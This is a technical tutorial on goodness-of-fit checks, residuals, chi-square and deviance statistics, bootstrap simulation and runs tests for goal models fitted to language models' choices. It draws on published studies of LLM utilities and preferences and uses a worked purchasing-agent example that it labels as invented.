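# Goodness-of-fit and posterior predictive checks on AI behavioral data

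## Goal models, predicted choices and residuals

A goodness-of-fit check compares observations with a statistical model's predictions to judge whether the differences look like chance. Researchers often describe AI systems by attributing goals to them, and they use these checks to test the descriptions. To attribute a goal, they give a large language model (LLM) a series of choices, estimate the utilities, or degrees of preference, that best account for its answers, and conclude, for example, that it avoids risk or buys whatever is cheapest. The estimated utilities rarely fit every choice. Some of the error is chance, because LLMs usually produce their answers partly at random and may answer the same question differently the second time. Some of it may arise because the attributed goal is wrong, either in general or in a few situations.

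To help tell these apart, researchers can use summary statistics of overall fit, tests on the order in which errors occur, and comparisons of predicted probabilities with observed frequencies (calibration). They can also run posterior predictive checks, simulating new datasets from the fitted model to see whether the real one would stand out among them.

### From a goal to a predicted probability

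A goal model is a statistical model that gives a system a utility or cost function and predicts the probability of each available action. To build one, the researcher lists the options in each situation, gives each option a utility, and picks a choice rule that turns the utilities into probabilities. The probabilities allow for occasional mistakes. For example, a goal model of a mouse that wants cheese can give some probability to a wrong turn, whereas a single wrong turn would refute a prediction that the mouse always walks towards the cheese.

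The most common choice rule is the softmax, also known as the logit:

P(i) = exp(α uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(α uⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the utility of option i, and the sum runs over all the options. The parameter α is the choice sensitivity, which sets how sharply the probabilities respond to differences in utility. At α = 0 every option is equally likely, and as α grows, the probability of the best option approaches 1. For example, if two offers for the same item are priced at $100 and $110, and utility is minus the price in dollars, the cheaper offer has a probability of 73% at α = 0.1 and 90% at α = 0.22.

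The mouse example comes from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that an observer may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behavior. The mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. With a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the softmax reproduces the 80% at α = 0.69. This model gives the mouse's actual moves an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a model that guesses at random. The difference, 0.19, is the paper's measure of how goal-directed the mouse is. A mouse that never misses scores 0.69.

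Two arguments support the softmax over other rules with the same general shape. MacDermott and colleagues derive it as the most random behavior that attains a given average utility, which adds as few assumptions as possible to the goal itself. In an older argument, the economist Daniel McFadden assumes that each option's utility receives a random shock and that the chooser takes the option with the highest total. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities are exactly the softmax. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted Thurstone's rule to the pairwise choices of 23 LLMs among 500 described outcomes. This rule instead treats each utility as a draw from a normal distribution, so that P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each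 utility and Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

The scale of the utilities and the choice sensitivity α can't be estimated separately from choices, because doubling every utility and halving α leaves every choice probability unchanged. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) therefore sets the utility of the worst consequence to 0 and that of the best to 1, and compares sensitivities only between experiments that share this scale.

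Choice sensitivity is also easy to confuse with sampling temperature, a setting on the LLM itself. An LLM writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score, called a logit, for every possible token, divides the scores by the temperature, and applies the softmax formula to get the probabilities from which it draws. So when the answer to a choice is a single token such as "A" or "B", the LLM chooses by softmax, as Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. In their set-up, the choice sensitivity that a researcher can recover from sampled answers equals the strength of utility's effect on the logits divided by the temperature. The temperature therefore affects the sensitivity but doesn't determine it alone. With the temperature fixed at 1, the strength of utility's effect on the logits differed by a factor of almost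 forty between the open-weight models Llama 3.1 (8B) and Gemma 4 (31B).

A softmax goal model can be wrong for an LLM even though the LLM picks tokens by softmax, because the logits need not follow any stable utility. The model implies that the odds between two options stay the same when a third is added. Buchanan and Foster added a third investment that was plainly worse than the other two and scored twelve LLMs on how well the original odds held up, with 1 meaning no change. The scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92. A goal model can therefore rank the options correctly and still have the wrong choice rule.

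Goal models of real AI agents tend to include variables besides the goal. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three LLMs mock shopping pages with eight products each, using 500 randomly varied pages in each of eight product categories. They then fitted a softmax model to the purchases. Its utility included price, rating and number of reviews, which a shopper might be expected to care about, but also the product's position on the page. For Claude Sonnet 4, the odds of buying a product in the top row were about 3.4 times the odds of buying an identical one directly below it. A model with only price and ratings would leave that effect in its residuals.

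### Residuals

Let y be 1 if the system took a given action and 0 if it did not, and let p be the probability the goal model gave that action. The raw residual is y − p. If p is 0.9, the residual is +0.1 when the system takes the action and −0.9 when it does not. The residual can be zero only if p is 0 or 1.

A goal model that is exactly true still leaves residuals, because their size mostly reflects how random the behavior is. Over 1,000 choices with a true probability of 0.9, about 900 residuals will be +0.1 and about 100 will be −0.9. They average about zero, but their average square is about 0.09, which is p(1−p), and more data does not reduce it. For a system that chooses 50:50, the true model's average squared residual is 0.25. A false model that predicts 0.8 for an action that occurs 90% of the time has an average squared residual of only 0.10.

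A true model does rule out predictable residuals. If its probabilities are right, knowing which supplier was involved, what happened on the previous choice, or how the prompt was worded doesn't help predict whether the next residual will be positive or negative. Error is patterned when residuals can be predicted from order, situation or input, and so are not explained by the chance the model allows for.

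Looking for patterns across many choices requires residuals on a common scale. As Rodríguez, in *Regression Diagnostics for Binary Data*, notes, yes/no observations have different variances, and the usual remedy is to divide by the standard deviation. This gives the Pearson residual:

r = (y − p) / √(p(1−p))

The two possible Pearson residuals are +0.33 and −3.0 at p = 0.9, and +1 and −1 at p = 0.5. When the model is true, Pearson residuals have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1 for any p. A third kind, the deviance residual, is the square root of −2 times the log of the probability the model gave to the observed outcome, with the same sign as the raw residual.

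A single residual carries little information. A tutorial from the University of Virginia Library shows this with 200 intensive-care patients and a model that predicts death from age and whether the patient arrived unconscious. A plot of one residual per patient shows only some roughly parallel lines, since each patient either died or did not. Grouping patients by age and state of consciousness turns the 200 cases into 76 groups, each with a count of deaths, and makes the plot readable. Of the six conscious patients aged 75, three died. The fitted model gave each of them about a 20% chance of dying, or 1.2 expected deaths in the group. For a group of n cases with Y occurrences and predicted probability p, the Pearson residual is (Y − np) / √(np(1−p)), which here is about 1.8. Most of the groups were still tiny, because a hospital can't choose to admit more patients of a given age.

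### Tests, likelihood, priors

The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested. In a check of fit, it is usually that the goal model is correct and any differences between its predictions and the data are due to chance. The researcher chooses a test statistic, a number that measures how far the data are from the model's predictions. The p-value is the probability that the test statistic would be at least as large as the observed value if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. Researchers commonly reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a model that is wrong in a specified way, so the same test can have different power against a goal model that is slightly wrong everywhere and one that is badly wrong in one place.

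Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value depends on "every other assumption" in the model as well as the hypothesis being tested. A small p-value means that the data would be unusual if all the assumptions held, but it does not identify which one failed. For a goal model, the failed assumption could be the utilities, the softmax, or the independence of the choices. A large p-value means only that the data are not unusual under the model, and they may be no more unusual under a rival goal.

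The likelihood of a parameter value is the probability of the observed data if that value were correct. The Virginia tutorial uses the example of five coin tosses with three heads. The likelihood is 0.4³ × 0.6² = 0.023 for a 40% chance of heads and 0.031 for a 50% chance, and it is highest at 60%, the observed share of heads. A likelihood is not the probability that the parameter has that value. Calculating that probability also requires a prior, a distribution over the possible values before the data come in. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior, the distribution after the data.

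If an LLM chooses the best option in every question, the likelihood keeps rising as its choice sensitivity α goes to infinity, and only the prior keeps the estimate finite. Helzner began with a prior centered on a sensitivity of 1, but replaced it for his experiments on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet because, for problems of that size, it put most of its weight on agents that choose almost at random.

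### How data from AI systems differ

An LLM can answer the same prompt forty times, each time in a fresh context with no trace of its earlier answers, whereas a person would remember them, get bored and want payment. Repeat queries also cost little. Helzner collected about 300 choices from each LLM on each task at each of five temperatures, and Buchanan and Foster ran every query in an isolated session. The answers to one prompt are then independent draws, like tosses of one coin, and can easily be grouped, which the hospital data barely allowed.

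This independence holds only for a given prompt and a given LLM, and providers change their LLMs. Allouah and colleagues found that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the bottom row of the page, while the official release preferred the top. When an agent makes many purchases in one long session, its choices may also depend on the session's history. And at a temperature of zero, forty repeat queries will mostly return the same answer, so they amount to one observation. The "chance" in the goal model then has to come from differences between prompts that it leaves out.

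With open-weight LLMs, sampling may be unnecessary, because a single run on a prompt yields the logits and therefore the exact probability of each answer. Buchanan and Foster did this for seven such LLMs choosing between investments. After they averaged out the effect of listing order, a utility equal to expected return minus a penalty for risk accounted for between 89% and 98% of the variation in the logit gaps. They attribute the remainder to a fault in the assumed utility, because the prompt fixes the logits and there is no sampling noise. For most closed LLMs, they had to sample repeatedly and use the ordinary statistics for sampled data. The logit method also works best for one-token answers. They tested only LLMs that answer without reasoning first, and when a system writes pages of reasoning before it chooses, no single logit gives the probability of its choice.

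### A constructed example

The following case and its numbers are invented, but the numbers are plausible. In a real experiment, Allouah and colleagues offered GPT-4.1 products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, and it did not choose the cheapest about 9% of the time.

A company's LLM purchasing agent makes 2,000 purchases, 40 from each of 50 suppliers. For each purchase, the supplier offers two equivalent items at different prices, and the agent picks one in a fresh context. An analyst attributes to the agent the goal of buying the cheaper item. The goal model assigns that item a utility of 1 and the other a utility of 0, with a single choice sensitivity, so it predicts that the agent buys the cheaper item with the same probability in all 2,000 cases. The agent actually does so 90% of the time with 49 of the suppliers and 50% of the time with the other one.

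Suppose the counts match these rates exactly. The agent buys the cheapest option 1,764 times from the 49 suppliers and 20 times from the odd one, 1,784 times in all. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the fixed probability is the observed share, 1,784 / 2,000 = 0.892, which corresponds to a choice sensitivity of 2.11.

Every purchase of the cheapest option then has a raw residual of +0.108 and a Pearson residual of +0.35, and every other purchase has −0.892 and −2.87. These values are the same for all 50 suppliers, so no single purchase identifies the odd supplier. The raw residuals add up to zero over the whole dataset. The odd supplier differs only in its proportion of negative residuals, which is 20 of 40, against 4 of 40 for each of the others.

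## Accuracy, chi-square and deviance as measures of overall fit

Studies of AI preferences usually report a goal model's fit as its accuracy, the share of choices in which the system picked the option with the highest predicted probability. In the purchasing example, the analyst's goal model always predicts the cheaper item, so its accuracy is 89.2%. A better goal model, with the true rate for each supplier, would have the same accuracy. It would also predict the cheaper item for the 49 ordinary suppliers, and for the odd one, either prediction would be right in 20 of the 40 purchases.

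### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Mazeika and colleagues measured the Thurstone model's accuracy on pairs of outcomes held out of the fit. Held-out pairs are important because the model has 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each of 500 outcomes, and can fit some of the noise in its own data. They also test whether the LLM's answers roughly follow a single ranking, since only then can the model predict the choice between two outcomes from how each fared against others. Accuracy rose steadily with the scale of the LLM, and they conclude that a utility function describes larger LLMs better.

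Before scoring, they converted the probabilities to hard labels, counting any share above one half simply as a preference. Suppose the model predicts a 0.55 probability that the LLM chooses a kayak over a horse, and the LLM picks the kayak in 95% of queries. Both numbers are above one half, so the pair counts as a success, although the prediction is off by 40 percentage points. If the LLM picks the kayak in 45% of queries, the pair counts as a failure, although the prediction is off by only 10 points.

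Hard labels also carry sampling noise. In most of the experiments, each label came from ten queries. If the true probability is 0.55, most of the ten answers favor the less likely outcome 26% of the time, and the answers tie 23% of the time, so even a true model mispredicts many close pairs. The larger LLMs gave more decisive answers, so they had fewer close pairs. Some of the rise in accuracy with scale may therefore come from less noisy labels rather than better-fitting utilities.

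Accuracy also depends on the choice of pairs. Mazeika and colleagues chose their queries adaptively, favoring pairs with close estimated utilities because those are the most informative for fitting. Any goal model scores lower on such pairs than on randomly drawn ones, so accuracies from studies with different selection rules aren't comparable. Mazeika and colleagues also selected data by fit in some later analyses. To estimate how many units of one good an LLM would trade for another, they fitted a logarithmic curve to each good's utilities and dropped any good whose mean squared error exceeded 0.05, which is partly why the remaining curves fit well.

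Asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers markedly raised held-out accuracy. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and always took the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that LLMs use "always pick A" to express indifference when the prompt forces a choice, and averaging turns these answers into a 50:50 preference. A constant bonus for the label "A", added to the utility of whichever option comes first, would produce the same answers, because a small bonus decides the choice only when the utilities are close. The improvement in accuracy is therefore not evidence for one explanation over the other.

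A good fit on pairwise questions also doesn't guarantee that the utilities predict effort, responses to incentives or free-text answers. When the LLMs could answer in their own words, the largest ones named the option with the highest fitted utility in just over 60% of questions.

### A cost function for medical decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, fitted a goal model to decisions with uncertain outcomes. They gave an LLM a patient's clinical details and asked it, in separate prompts, how likely the patient was to have a certain condition and whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The goal model has three parameters, the costs of a false positive, a false negative and a deferral. For example, if these costs are 1, 4 and 0.5, and the LLM puts the probability of the condition at 30%, the expected cost is 0.7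 for diagnosing it, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring. A softmax turns the expected costs into choice probabilities, and the researchers estimated the three parameters by maximum likelihood.

Their consistency score is the percentage of cases in which the LLM chose the action with the lowest expected cost under the fitted costs. The softmax gives that action the highest probability, so the score is an accuracy after thresholding. They computed it for four LLM configurations in four domains: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. Each column below gives the score under one set of conditions, pooled across the four domains.

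| LLM | Costs the LLM itself stated | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted, with its own probability in the prompt | Fitted, with the true probability in the prompt | Fitted, after a prompt specifying costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 82.2 | 86.9 | 89.8 | 77.4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 74.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 77.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 | 85.0 | 90.6 | 76.7 |
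| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 94.5 | 98.8 | 73.7 |

Costs fitted to an LLM's decisions describe those decisions better than the costs the LLM states when asked. This comparison is the most informative use of the score, but it favors the fitted costs, because the researchers estimated them from the same decisions they then scored. The advantage is probably small, since there are only three parameters.

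The level of the score is harder to interpret. Under the baseline prompt, some of the LLMs deferred in almost every case, and the fitted cost of deferring was near zero. A system that defers 95% of the time scores about 95% against such a cost function, but we can learn almost nothing from that score about how the system weighs a missed illness against a false alarm. A useful benchmark would be the score of a rule that always predicts the LLM's most common action.

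Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the fitted costs predict what happens when the prompt changes. When they told an LLM which costs to use, the improvement in its decisions correlated at 0.56 with the improvement the goal model predicted. When they instead gave it the true probability of illness, the correlation was −0.26. The prediction assumed that the LLM's costs would stay the same while its beliefs improved, but with a probability in the prompt, the LLMs behaved as if deferring had a higher cost. Re-estimating the costs from the new decisions raised the correlations to 0.91 and 0.75, but this uses the same decisions to fit the costs and to test them. A cost function can therefore describe most decisions under one prompt and still fail to predict decisions under a slightly different one.

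### Pearson's chi-square and the deviance

Repeat queries make a stricter test possible, because they give an observed share for each prompt, which the analyst can compare with the predicted probability while allowing for chance. Suppose the analyst sends prompt i to the LLM nᵢ times, the LLM takes the action Yᵢ times, and the goal model predicts a probability pᵢ. Pearson's chi-square statistic is the sum of the squared Pearson residuals of these groups:

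X² = Σᵢ (Yᵢ − nᵢpᵢ)² / (nᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

If the predicted probabilities are right, each term averages 1. In the kayak example, with 40 queries, a prediction of 0.55 means 22 expected choices. The term is 25.9 if the LLM picks the kayak 38 times (95%) and 1.6 if it picks it 18 times (45%). The large miss now counts for much more than the small one, as it should.

The deviance compares the goal model with a saturated model, which has one free probability for each prompt and sets it equal to the observed share. A saturated model attributes no goal to the system and fits the data as closely as any model of this kind can. The deviance is twice the difference between the two log likelihoods:

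G² = 2 Σᵢ [Yᵢ ln(Yᵢ / nᵢpᵢ) + (nᵢ − Yᵢ) ln((nᵢ − Yᵢ) / (nᵢ(1 − pᵢ)))]

A term with a count of zero contributes nothing. For the prompt with 38 kayaks out of 40, the deviance is 32.7.

Fitting the goal model moves its predictions closer to the data, which makes both statistics smaller. The degrees of freedom correct for this because they equal the number of prompts minus the number of parameters the analyst estimated. If the goal model is true and every prompt has enough queries, X² and G² both approximately follow a chi-square distribution, whose mean is the degrees of freedom and whose variance is twice that. A value of either statistic far above the mean gives a small p-value.

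Neither statistic can measure fit when each prompt is sampled only once. Suppose the analyst of the purchasing agent treats each of the 2,000 purchases as a separate prompt. X² is then exactly 2,000 on 1,999 degrees of freedom, which looks like a perfect fit, and G² is 1,369, which looks even better. Both depend only on the overall rate of 89.2%. They would be the same whether the 216 purchases of the more expensive item all came from five or six suppliers or were spread evenly, with four or five from each supplier. The analyst therefore has to pool purchases into cells, and the choice of cells determines which errors the test can detect.

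### Ten queries for each of 10,296 pairs

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) used a design that supports such a test. The study starts from 48 educational principles that a panel of experts drew up and rated. For each principle, Autenrieth wrote one scenario that embodies it, one neutral scenario and one that contradicts it. The resulting 144 scenarios form 10,296 pairs. GPT-5.1 chose between the scenarios in each pair ten times, five times in each order, at a temperature of 1, for a total of 102,960 queries. Autenrieth then fitted the same Thurstone model as Mazeika and colleagues.

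The model has 144 means and 144 variances. Its predictions stay the same if a constant is added to every mean, or if all the means and standard deviations are multiplied by the same number, so 286 of the 288 parameters are free. With one cell for each pair, there are 10,296 − 286 = 10,010 degrees of freedom. If the model were true and the chi-square approximation held, the statistic would have a mean of about 10,010 and a standard deviation of about 141.

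The results section measures fit by accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 and by transitivity, and gives no chi-square or deviance. Autenrieth's fitted utilities predicted the preferred scenario in 9,554 of the 10,296 pairs (92.79%), the same pairs used to fit them. Of 10,000 randomly drawn triples of scenarios, only 22 contained a cycle, in which GPT-5.1 preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce cycles in about a quarter of triples. Both results support the claim that a single ranking accounts for most of the choices, but neither tests the predicted probabilities, because both use only the direction of each preference.

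The design also made many of the pairs easy. In 2,304 of them, the choice is between a scenario that embodies a principle and one that contradicts a principle. GPT-5.1 gave the same answer in all ten queries for 7,606 pairs, or 74%. It split five to five on 1,018 pairs, which have no majority answer to predict. If the scoring assigned these ties to one side arbitrarily, they would account for about 500 of the 742 failures, and the accuracy would depend heavily on that choice.

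The ties also matter for X² and G², which assume that the answers within a cell are independent draws with one probability. A fair coin tossed ten times splits five to five in about 25% of trials and gives some other mixed result in nearly all the rest. Autenrieth's data contain 1,672 pairs with other mixed results, so coin-tossing could explain at most about 550 of the 1,018 ties. (One of the paper's tables implies more ties, about 18% of pairs, which would leave even more unexplained.) The rest probably come from the tendency, seen in GPT-4o, to give the same letter in both orders.

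A pair like this has no sampling variation. If the fitted probability is 0.5, the pair's term in X² is exactly 0, whereas terms average 1 when the model is true. Hundreds of such pairs would lower the total and could offset real misfit elsewhere. Giving each order its own cell, with five queries per cell, avoids this. An LLM that always answers "A" then chooses a given scenario five times out of five in one order and never in the other, and each cell contributes 5 to X². The test would reject the goal model, and the analyst could respond by adding a bonus for the label "A" to the utility.

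### Few repeats and extreme probabilities

The chi-square distribution is only an approximation, and it is reliable only when every cell has enough expected answers of each kind. A common rule of thumb is at least five. With ten queries, a cell meets this rule only if the predicted probability is exactly 0.5, so almost none of Autenrieth's pairs would qualify.

The approximation is worst for the decisive preferences that make up most of the data. Suppose a goal model predicts 0.999 for the preferred scenario in each of the 7,606 unanimous pairs, and this is the true probability. If the study ran again, about 76 of these pairs would contain a contrary answer by chance, and each would add about 98 to X². The total would still average 7,606, but its standard deviation would be about 880, compared with 123 under the chi-square distribution. A test at the 0.05 level would reject this true model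 more than a third of the time.

The deviance, G², could accept a false model on the same kind of data that could lead X² to reject a true one. In the same example, each pair contributes about 0.09 to G² on average, when it should contribute 1. The total would be around 700 on more than 7,000 degrees of freedom, so the test would accept almost any goal model.

Larger differences in utility make X² even less stable. If two scenarios are 6 units apart and each utility has a variance of 1, the Thurstone model gives the better one a probability of 0.99999. One contrary answer in ten would then add about 9,000 to X², nearly the total expected from all 10,296 pairs. That single answer would decide the result of the whole test, though it might also reveal a real fault in the model, since a normal distribution gives occasional slips very little probability.

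A parametric bootstrap solves the problem of the reference distribution by simulation. The analyst fits the goal model and uses its probabilities to draw ten artificial answers for each pair. The result is a replicated dataset with the same size and design as the real one, in which the goal model is true by construction. The analyst refits the model to the artificial answers, computes X² or G², and repeats the procedure perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of replicated datasets with a statistic at least as large as the real one. The method makes no assumption about the number of queries per cell, and it takes computing time but no further queries to the LLM.

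The analyst has to refit the model to each replicated dataset. Fitting the parameters to the real answers lowers the real statistic, by about 286 in a design like Autenrieth's, or two standard deviations. A replicated dataset scored with the original parameters doesn't get this reduction, so the model would appear to fit the real data better than it does. The simulation also has to copy how the researcher collected the data. If the real LLM favors the label "A" and the simulated one does not, the comparison is wrong.

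The analyst can compute accuracy on each of the same replicated datasets, with the same ten queries and the same rule for ties, to see what a true goal model would score. If the replicated accuracies were around 93%, Autenrieth's 92.79% would be about as high as a true model would score. If they were around 98%, the shortfall of more than 500 pairs would need another explanation.

### Fit without sampling noise

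With more queries, any test of this kind can detect smaller errors. Suppose the goal model predicts 0.55 and the true probability is 0.60. The error adds about 0.1 to the expected deviance with ten queries and about 10 with 1,000. Recorded logits have no sampling noise, so they are equivalent to infinitely many queries. Any gap between the predicted and recorded probabilities then shows that the goal model is not exactly right. A p-value is no longer useful, and the researcher has to ask how large the gaps are.

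Buchanan and Foster give an example of a very good fit. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) until its logits followed a utility function with a chosen risk penalty, and did this for two penalties. On menus outside the training data, the fitted utility accounted for 99.9% and 99.4% of the variation in the logit gaps, compared with 88.6% for the same LLM before fine-tuning. The estimated penalties were 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001, and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. According to the paper, both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but based on its reported standard errors, the estimates are about 4 and 3.5 standard errors from the targets. These errors are small for most purposes, and they are statistically significant only because the data contain so little noise.

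The reported pseudo-R² for the five closed LLMs ranged from 0.43 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.89 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Pseudo-R² usually measures the model's gain in log likelihood over a model with no explanatory variables, as a share of the maximum possible gain. A goal model that correctly predicts a 90% preference in every menu, with the preferred option equally often first and second, has a pseudo-R² of only 0.53. A low value can therefore mean that the LLM chooses rather randomly, rather than that the goal model is wrong. Since each estimation menu received 20 queries, the design would have allowed a deviance test with 797 degrees of freedom (one cell for each of the 800 menu versions, minus three parameters).

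Buchanan and Foster also ran six diagnostics that test requirements any stable utility must meet, whatever its formula. They scored each of the twelve LLMs from 0 to 1 on each diagnostic, averaging over many menus.

| Diagnostic | What it requires | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The LLM answers with one of the offered labels | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with more return and less risk gets the higher probability | 1.00 for all |
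| Continuity | As one portfolio gradually improves, the preference passes through indifference | 1.00 for all |
| Transitivity | Three pairwise preferences do not form a cycle | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios get equal probabilities | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | A clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.12 to 0.92 |

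Monotonicity and continuity held everywhere, and transitivity and completeness held with a few exceptions. Llama 3.1 (70B), which put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the labels, had the lowest completeness score. Reflexivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives failed widely. The scoring rules explain part of this difference. Scores for monotonicity, continuity and transitivity depend only on the direction of a preference, so an LLM that gives the better portfolio a 51% probability gets a full score, whereas scores for reflexivity and independence compare the probabilities themselves. The results resemble a good accuracy combined with a poor chi-square, because the LLMs rank portfolios consistently but the strength of their preferences shifts with the presentation.

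The paper argues that failures of reflexivity have no economic cost, because an LLM that always picks the first of two identical portfolios ends up with the same portfolio anyway. It also says that failures of reflexivity and independence are strongly associated, and suggests that sensitivity to position causes both. But the correlation across the twelve pairs of scores is only about 0.24. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.00 on reflexivity and 0.80 on independence, while Gemma 2 (9B) scored 0.80 and 0.33.

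Independence is the most direct test of the softmax rule. If adding the third portfolio changes the log odds between the other two by D, the score is 2 / (1 + exp(|D|)). The lowest score, for Gemma 4 (31B), means the odds change by a factor of about 15, while the highest, for Llama 3.1 (8B), means they change by about 17%.

These scores also depend on choice sensitivity, which is far higher for Gemma 4 than for Llama 3.1 (8B). Dividing the change in log odds by the sensitivity gives a shift of roughly 2 percentage points of expected return for Gemma 4 and 4 for Llama. The conversion is rough because the published scores are averages, but it reverses the order of the two LLMs. Sensitivity also affected the scores in fine-tuning experiments. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) towards the same risk penalty with target sensitivities of 1, 2 and 4, and the independence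 scores were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50 respectively.

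## Runs and autocorrelation tests on the order of errors

Accuracy, X² and G² stay the same if the analyst shuffles the purchasing agent's 2,000 purchases, but the order of the purchases can still contain evidence against the goal model. If the model is right, a purchase of the more expensive item is as likely just after another one as anywhere else. The runs test and the autocorrelation of residuals can detect whether such purchases bunch together or alternate instead. The meaning of a rejection depends on how the analyst ordered the data, because the same choices can look random in the order they were collected and far from random when sorted by price.

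### The runs test

A run is an unbroken stretch of the same symbol. The Wald-Wolfowitz runs test compares the number of runs in a sequence with the number expected if the order were random.

The first step is to code each choice as one of two symbols, for example 1 if the system took the option with the highest predicted probability and 0 if it did not. Coin flips already have two symbols. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked several LLMs to flip 20 fair coins, and one of GPT-4's answers was HTHHTTHTTHHTTTHHTHHT. The next step is to count the runs. This answer has ten heads, ten tails and 12 runs (H, T, HH, TT, H, TT, HH, TTT, HH, T, HH, T).

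The last step is to compare the count with its distribution under the null hypothesis, which is that every arrangement of these ten heads and ten tails is equally likely. With n₁ symbols of one kind, n₂ of the other and N in all, two neighboring places hold different symbols with probability 2n₁n₂ / (N(N − 1)). There are N − 1 neighboring pairs, and every switch starts a new run, so the mean and variance of the number of runs are:

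μ = 1 + 2n₁n₂ / N

σ² = (μ − 1)(μ − 2) / (N − 1)

For GPT-4's answer, μ is 11 and σ is 2.18, so 12 runs is 0.5 standard deviations above the mean. Another of its answers had 14 runs, which is 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. Neither count is unusual by itself.

A run count far below the mean indicates that like choices cluster. A count far above it indicates that the system switches too often, which *Tests for randomness in a run chart*, a help page for the statistics program Minitab, calls "mixtures". The p-value usually comes from a normal approximation, which Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Runs Test* describes as quite good with at least 10 observations of each kind. With fewer, the analyst can calculate an exact p-value by counting the arrangements.

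If an LLM always answers "A" and each of two options comes first in five of ten queries, it chooses each option five times. X² misses this pattern, but the exact runs test can detect it. If the analyst alternates which option comes first, the LLM's choices alternate too, which gives 10 runs. Only two of the 252 ways to arrange five choices of each kind have 10 runs, so the one-sided p-value is 0.008. If the analyst asks five times in one order and then five times in the other, the result is 2 runs, which is just as rare. But if the analyst shuffles the queries, the number of runs will usually be near the expected 6, and the test won't detect the pattern.

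In the purchasing example, n₁ is 1,784 and n₂ is 216, so μ is 386.3 and σ is 8.6. If the odd supplier's 40 purchases are scattered at random through the list, the expected number of runs is about 386, as it would be for a true goal model. If they are consecutive and in the middle of the list, neighboring purchases differ with probability 0.5 within the odd supplier's block and at its two edges, and with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 elsewhere. The expected number of runs is then 1 + 1,958 × 0.18 + 41 × 0.5 = 373.9, which is 12.4 runs, or 1.4 standard deviations, below μ. A test at the 0.05 level would miss the odd supplier more often than not, although the agent buys the more expensive item from this supplier five times as often as from the others.

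### When the predicted probabilities differ

The formulas for μ and σ² assume that every choice has the same probability, whereas most goal models predict a different one for each situation. Suppose a goal model correctly predicts a probability of 0.95 for 1,000 purchases with a large price gap and 0.55 for 1,000 with a small one, and the analyst lists the large gaps first. The first half then has few switches and the second half many, for an expected total of 591 runs. The formulas use only the totals, 1,500 and 500, and give a mean of 751 with a standard deviation of 16.8. The expected count is more than nine standard deviations below that mean, so the test would reject a true model.

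Replacing the choices with the signs of their residuals doesn't help. With a yes/no outcome, the sign depends only on whether the system took the action, so the signs repeat the sequence of choices. The signs do add information in a regression with a continuous outcome, where they show whether each observation lies above or below the fitted curve.

The correct mean comes from the goal model's own probabilities. If pₜ is the probability of the action in choice t, the expected number of runs is:

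E(R) = 1 + Σₜ [pₜ(1 − pₜ₊₁) + (1 − pₜ)pₜ₊₁]

The sum runs over the N − 1 neighboring pairs and gives the 591 in the example. To get the whole distribution, the analyst uses the parametric bootstrap, as for X², and keeps the simulated choices in the same order as the real ones.

### Autocorrelation and the Ljung-Box statistic

Pearson residuals cope better with varying probabilities, because they put all choices on a common scale. The lag-k autocorrelation measures how strongly each residual is related to the one k places earlier. For n residuals r₁ to rₙ with average r̄, it is:

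ρ̂ₖ = Σₜ (rₜ − r̄)(rₜ₊ₖ − r̄) / Σₜ (rₜ − r̄)²

The numerator sums over the n − k pairs of residuals that are k places apart. If the residuals are independent, ρ̂ₖ is close to zero, with a standard error of about 1/√n.

When every choice has the same predicted probability, the lag-1 autocorrelation contains almost the same information as the number of runs. It is approximately 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected switches. For the purchasing agent, with the odd supplier's purchases in one block, it averages 0.032 with a standard error of 0.022, again about 1.4 standard errors.

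Longer lags add information, because a block of 40 unusual purchases raises the autocorrelation at every lag up to 39. The Ljung-Box statistic combines the first m lags into one number:

Q = n(n + 2) Σₖ ρ̂ₖ² / (n − k)

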